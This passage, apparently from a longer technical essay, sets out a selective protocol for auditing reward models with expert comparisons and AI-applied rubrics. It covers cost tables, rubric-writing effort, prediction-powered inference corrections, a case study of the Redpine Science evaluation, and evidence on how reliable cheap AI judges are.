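The parts described so far fit into one audit. Experts compare every pair of answers. Applying the rubric is slower, so an AI judge applies it to every answer, and experts apply it only to the pairs most likely to reveal a problem, plus a few chosen at random.

1. Collect pairs of answers and divide them by task into three sets: a working set for finding problems, an acceptance set for testing new rubric items, and a reporting set for the final results.
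2. Have an expert compare each pair in the working set without seeing the rubric and write a reason. Lock the choice and the reason.
3. Have an AI judge mark every answer against the rubric, and have the reward model score the same answers.
4. Select every pair on which the expert and the reward model disagree, and add a random tenth of the others. Mix the two groups so that the experts can't tell them apart.
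5. Have an expert mark both answers in each selected pair against the rubric, without seeing the AI judge's marks. Where the first expert's choice went against both the reward model and the rubric, ask two more experts to compare the pair.
6. Sort the disagreements by cause, draft new items and test them on the acceptance set.
7. Freeze the rubric. On the reporting set, report how often the reward model and the revised rubric each agree with the experts, and how often the experts agree with each other.

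Suppose the AI judge's marks in the invented audit of 200 pairs produce the same rubric totals as the expert's. Step 4 selects the 60 pairs on which the expert and the reward model conflict, plus 14 of the other 140. Step 5 sends two more experts the 36 pairs on which no other verdict matched the expert's.

### Why some pairs must be chosen at random

An error can show up as a conflict only if at least one of the three verdicts doesn't share it. If the lawyer hadn't looked up the overruled case, all three verdicts would have favored memo B, and the pair would have joined the 120 with no visible problem.

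More AI judges may not help, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with two "decision models", cheap classifiers that return a probability for each permitted mark without an explanation. On 84 of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev, three ordinary AI judges gave the same wrong mark 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these errors are disputable, since human raters had split on most of Jev's. But Han and Kim also cite research in which AI judges agreed with each other as much as people agree with each other, but agreed much less with people.

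A random sample gives every pair without a conflict some chance of a closer look, though 14 pairs is a small sample. If 7 of the 140 pairs contain a shared error, the chance of including at least one is 53% with a sample of 14 and 82% with a sample of 30.

Even then, someone has to notice the error, so the random pairs should go to a different expert, who compares the answers again before marking them and has time to look up the authorities. The 14 extra comparisons would take about 27 minutes at the speed of JudgmentBench's lawyers.

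### The cost of judging 200 pairs

The designs compare as follows for 200 pairs and 400 different answers, using the median times that Yang and colleagues recorded (1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per rubric score).

| Design | Comparisons | Rubric scores by experts | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 200 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Selective design | 272 | 148 | 20.4 |
| Rubric alone | 0 | 400 | 31.5 |
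| Both in full | 200 | 400 | 37.9 |

The selective design has 200 initial comparisons, two rubric scores for each of the 74 selected pairs, and two further opinions on 36 pairs:

$$200(1.92) + 148(4.73) + 72(1.92) \approx 1{,}222 \text{ minutes}$$

This protocol saves 17.6 hours over doing both the rubrics and the pairwise preferences in full. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' time at $125 to $1,000 an hour, depending on where they recruited them. At those rates, the saving is worth about $2,200 to $17,600.

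The rule in step 4 leaves out most of the 20 pairs on which only the rubric disagrees. Sending those to experts as well, along with a random tenth of the remaining 120, would raise the total to 23.2 hours. The extra time would be worthwhile if the auditor suspects that the expert and the reward model share a bias toward long memos.

The cost rises with the number of conflicts. The next table assumes that 60% of conflicts still need two more opinions, as in the example.

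| Pairs in conflict | Selective design | Saving over both in full |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | 13.2 hours | 24.8 hours |
| 60 (30%) | 20.4 hours | 17.6 hours |
| 100 (50%) | 27.6 hours | 10.3 hours |
| 120 (60%) | 31.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 160 (80%) | 38.4 hours | −0.5 hours |

Each extra conflict adds about 10.8 minutes of expert time, so the selective design stops saving time at about 157 conflicts, or 79% of pairs. A real audit is unlikely to have that many, since even a reward model that chose at random would conflict with the expert on only about half the pairs. The comparison also understates the saving, because it leaves second opinions out of the full design, and an auditor who used both methods on every pair would want them too. If both designs include second opinions, the selective one takes less expert time unless every pair is in conflict.

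The saving can also disappear when many pairs share answers. Suppose the 200 pairs come from 20 tasks, each with five answers compared in every combination. Experts can score all 100 answers in 7.9 hours. If the selection were spread evenly, the 74 selected pairs would include about 84 of those answers. Skipping the other 16 saves little more than an hour, less than the 2.3 hours that the second opinions take, so the auditor might as well have experts score all 100.

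Slow comparisons have a similar effect. If a comparison takes more than about 17 minutes while a rubric score still takes 4.73 minutes, the 72 further opinions take more expert time than the 252 rubric scores that the selective design skips. GDPval's comparisons took over an hour, although rubric scoring would presumably have been slower on those tasks too.

All these totals are probably too low because they are based on median times, which barely reflect the time added by a few long evaluations. Yang and colleagues recorded 242 hours and 15 minutes of work, excluding 56 evaluations that lasted more than half an hour. That averages 4.8 minutes per evaluation across both formats, compared with about 3.3 minutes when estimated from the two medians. If both formats overrun by the same proportion, the selective design takes about 30 hours and doing both formats in full takes about 55.

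Other kinds of work can take far longer to grade. In *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing and peer feedback, grading one research proposal against its criteria took one to two hours. At that rate, skipping 252 rubric scores would save 252 to 504 hours.

### The cost of writing and revising rubrics

These figures assume that the rubrics already exist. To produce the rubrics for PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks with 19,356 criteria, or about six tasks and 106 criteria each. A second expert reviewed and edited each task, and an automated check looked for badly formed criteria. Finally, an independent expert reviewed each criterion and marked 93.9% of them as valid. This is weak evidence that the rubrics cover everything that matters, because the final review considered only the criteria already written.

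*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports how long twenty clinicians took to write rubrics for Hyperscribe, an AI system that turns recordings of medical consultations into entries in the patient's record. For each case, a clinician picked the best and worst of three to five AI-written notes and then wrote a rubric. An AI judge scored each of the two notes three times with the rubric. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest score.

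The clinicians reported 919 hours of work for 3,108 accepted rubrics, or 17.7 minutes each. At $100 an hour, each accepted rubric cost about $29.50. The rubrics used in the study had a median of only five criteria, and clinicians could start from a draft. The clinicians created 5,797 rubrics, and only about half passed the test. The researchers used 1,646, so the reported hours come to nearly 34 minutes per rubric used. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work.

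The test uses the same two notes the author has just read, so passing it doesn't show that the rubric would work on new notes.

The time experts need to write rubrics for the 200 legal pairs depends mostly on the number of tasks. The last column assumes rubrics as long as PRBench's and the clinicians' rate of about 3.5 minutes per criterion.

| Tasks | Pairs per task | Five criteria each | 17.6 criteria each |
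|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 12 hours | 42 hours |
| 200 | 1 | 59 hours | 208 hours |

Writing a separate rubric for every pair could therefore take several times as many expert hours as all the judging. Using several pairs per task reduces those hours, but the audit then covers fewer kinds of legal question. The auditor can reuse the rubrics in later audits, while the comparisons apply only to the answers the experts read.

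An AI model could write the rubrics for about $0.02 each, which is what Shah and colleagues paid. They ranked notes with AI-written and clinician-written rubrics and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ. On notes from the first four versions of Hyperscribe, two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other (0.47 to 0.57) more than an AI rubric agreed with a clinician's (0.34 to 0.44). On the last three versions, agreement between AI and clinician rubrics (0.42 to 0.46) was as high as or higher than agreement between clinicians' rubrics (0.38 to 0.43).

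That reversal happened partly because the notes improved until most scored near the maximum, which made them harder to rank and lowered agreement between clinicians. Two rubrics can also produce similar rankings while checking different things, and the generated rubrics in RubricBench missed many of the experts' items. Having experts correct AI-drafted rubrics seems a better use of the saving than relying on AI rubrics alone.

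Revisions add more hours. For the benchmark *OfficeTown* (2026), 71 experts reviewed 32,274 criteria and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about one for every eight criteria. Finished rubrics can still contain mistakes. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts who had not written or reviewed the tasks attempted 96 of them from scratch and found a minor problem with the instructions, rubric or supporting data in 10%. The tasks took 1.37 hours on average, compared with the 1.70 that experts had estimated, so an auditor would do better to time a small pilot than to ask for estimates.

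With 40 tasks, five-item rubrics, and 100 pairs each in the acceptance and reporting sets, a fuller budget might look like this:

| Work | Expert hours |
|---|---|
| Selective judging of the 200 working pairs | 20.4 |
| Writing 40 rubrics | 11.8 |
| Comparing the 200 acceptance and reporting pairs | 6.4 |
| Marking three new items on the acceptance pairs | 10.0 |
| Scoring 30 random reporting pairs on the rubric | 4.7 |
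| **Total** | **53.3** |

The fourth row assumes one minute per mark, which is optimistic for an item that requires looking up a case. The table also leaves out the rubrics for any tasks that appear only in the acceptance and reporting sets. Judging the working pairs accounts for less than half the total.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few expert ones

AI labels are cheap enough to extend an audit to thousands of pairs, but they may be consistently wrong in one direction. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of expert labels to estimate and correct that bias. The AI judge labels all N items, and experts label a random sample of n:

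$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j \;+\; \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\right)$$

Here Y is the expert's label and f is the AI judge's. The first term is the experts' average. The bracket is the difference between the AI's average on everything and its average on the experts' sample, which adjusts for an unusual sample. The constant λ scales that adjustment. The original method sets it to 1, and a later version, PPI++, estimates it from the data.

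Suppose the auditor has 2,000 pairs and the working set of 200 is a random sample of them. The quantity to estimate is how often the reward model picks the wrong answer. A label is 1 if the expert, or the rubric as the AI judge applies it, disagrees with the reward model, and 0 otherwise. In the working set, the expert disagrees with the reward model on 30% of pairs and the rubric on 22%. Across all 2,000 pairs, the rubric disagrees on 24%. With λ at 1, the estimate is:

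$$0.30 + (0.24 - 0.22) = 0.32$$

The rubric alone would give 24%, understating the error rate by a quarter. The corrected estimate is 32%, but its 95% margin is 7.2 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the 30% estimate from the experts' labels alone. The margin is wider because the rubric and the expert disagree on 56 of the 200 pairs, so the AI labels add more noise than information. The best value of λ here is about 0.31, which gives an estimate of 30.6% and a margin of 6.1 points.

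A formula that Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends shows in advance whether the AI labels are worth having. It gives the number of expert labels that would be equally precise without AI help:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

The symbol ρ is the correlation between the AI's labels and the experts'. In the example, ρ² is only 0.08, so N_eff is 216. Having the AI apply the rubric to 1,800 more pairs is worth 16 extra expert comparisons, or about half an hour of a lawyer's time. If a better rubric raised ρ² to 0.6, the same number of AI labels would be worth 235 extra expert comparisons. Arawjo advises aiming for at least 0.4 and not using the AI judge below 0.2.

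High agreement doesn't remove the need for a correction. In Arawjo's simulations, significance tests run directly on AI ratings were most likely to produce false positives when agreement between the AI and people was around 0.80 to 0.90. This is probably because such a judge has little random error, so a small but consistent bias looks like a real effect.

The auditor must not adjust the AI judge's instructions after seeing the expert labels used for the correction, because that would make the judge's errors look smaller than they are. A rubric revised on the working set therefore needs fresh expert labels from the reporting set. Arawjo's software gives no corrected result with fewer than 15 expert labels, and he recommends at least 30. The random slice has 14 pairs, one short of the minimum, and enlarging it to 30 would add 2.5 hours of rubric scoring.

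Experts must also label a random sample, but under the selective design they label every conflict. The auditor can correct for this with weights. Suppose experts find that the AI judge's rubric marks picked the wrong winner in 15 of the 60 conflicts and in 2 of 14 pairs drawn at random from the other 140. Each random pair represents ten, so the estimate is 15 + 20 = 35 errors in 200 pairs, or 17.5%. Pooling the 74 labeled pairs without weights would give 23%. The weighted estimate is fragile, however, because one more error among the 14 random pairs would raise it by five percentage points.

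More elaborate methods choose each expert label based on what earlier labels showed. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting an expensive rating only where it is worth the cost. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most versions of prediction-powered inference don't work with labels chosen this way because they assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results, though newer extensions allow that dependence.

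*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a rule for dividing a fixed budget between n cheap labels and m expensive, trusted ones:

$$\frac{m}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{cheap}}}{c_{\text{trusted}}}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{cal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{eval}}}}$$

The two c terms are the costs per label. The σ² terms measure how much uncertainty comes from calibrating the cheap labels and from sampling the items. If the two σ² terms are equal and an expert label costs 100 times as much as an AI label, the auditor should buy one expert label for every ten AI labels. In the paper's experiment, putting trusted labels on about 17% of items would have given the most precise estimate, but the study used 5% to save money.

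### The Redpine Science evaluation

The company Redpine sells AI systems access to scientific papers. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, tested whether this access improved answers to 179 biomedical questions. Each question had two to four claims that a good answer should state. One version of an AI system could search only the web, and the other could also search Redpine. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found that the version with Redpine stated 80.1% of the required claims and the other 70.2%, a gain of 10.0 percentage points when computed before rounding (95% interval 5.8 to 14.2).

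Three experts then labelled both answers to 22 randomly chosen questions and found a gain of 24.9 points. But the sample was unusual, because the gain measured by the AI judge on those questions was 29.9 points. The researchers chose 18 more questions to cover both large and small gains, and one expert labelled each. Prediction-powered inference, which combined all the labels with weights, estimated the gain at 15.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

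The AI judge's own interval excludes zero and looks far more precise, but it doesn't allow for the judge being wrong. The corrected interval is wide largely because the AI judge recorded no difference on 88 of the questions and experts had labelled only two of those, so each of the two had to represent 44 questions. Applying the simple formula, with λ at 1, to the 22 random questions alone would give 10.0 + (24.9 − 29.9) = 5.0 points, a third of the published estimate.

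An auditor could easily repeat this mistake by spending nearly all of the experts' time on conflicts, because experts learn most from them. Pairs without conflicts are usually the majority and have a large effect on the overall error rate.

The experts also disagreed with each other about whether an answer stated a claim, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.53. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the AI judge adequate only if the experts' α reached 0.80, so they did not call it adequate, even though it matched the experts' majority label on 90% of claims.

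### Whether a cheap judge is good enough

With a good rubric, a cheap AI judge often grades about as well as an expensive one. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six inexpensive configurations of two AI models grade answers to 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Frontier models gave almost the same scores.

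Lin then removed parts of the rubrics for 12 questions. When the judges had the official answer but not the criteria, their reliability was 0.888, compared with 0.880 with the full rubric. When they had neither, it fell to 0.628. No human marked the answers, so the experiment can't show that the judges were right. On essays, the judges gave all six AI writers nearly the same score even with a detailed rubric.

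Comparisons with human marks are also fairly encouraging:

- On PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues measured agreement with experts using Cohen's κ, a form of kappa for two raters. It was 0.603 for the small model o4 Mini and 0.605 for GPT-4.1, about the same as between two experts (0.589). Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.535.
- *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, found that an open model with 27 billion parameters agreed with legal experts on 79.4% of rubric items (κ of 0.589).
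- In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model with 20 billion parameters agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 items, though the annotators were two of the paper's authors.
- In the Redpine evaluation, Jev found a gain of 9.5 points where Claude Sonnet 5 found 10.0, and it matched the experts' majority on 85% of claims.

Rao and Callison-Burch also found that the ordinary AI judges cost between 16 and 357 times as much as the decision models, yet each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. They then simulated sending the cheap model's uncertain marks to a more expensive judge. This usually cut costs, but with fast, lower-priced judges as the fallback it never raised accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, because the judges tended to be wrong on the same items.

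Consistent scoring is a poor reason to trust a cheap judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of human raters. A judge that is adequate for an audit may also fail as a source of rewards, as GPT-4o-mini did when Mahmoud and colleagues used its scores to train a model.

A cheaper judge saves almost nothing in a small audit. Marking 400 answers on five criteria takes 2,000 marks. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch paid, those marks would cost about $25 with the most expensive judge they tested, the same as 12 minutes of a lawyer's time at $125 an hour. Marking long memos would cost more, but the auditor can still afford the judge that agrees best with the experts. Price matters more in training, which can require millions of marks.

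The official answer was the part of the rubric that Lin's judges needed most, but most legal memos don't have one. An expert could supply a close substitute by listing, for each task, the governing authorities, what each court held and whether the decision is still in force. With that list, even a cheap judge should be able to mark memo B down for its overruled case.
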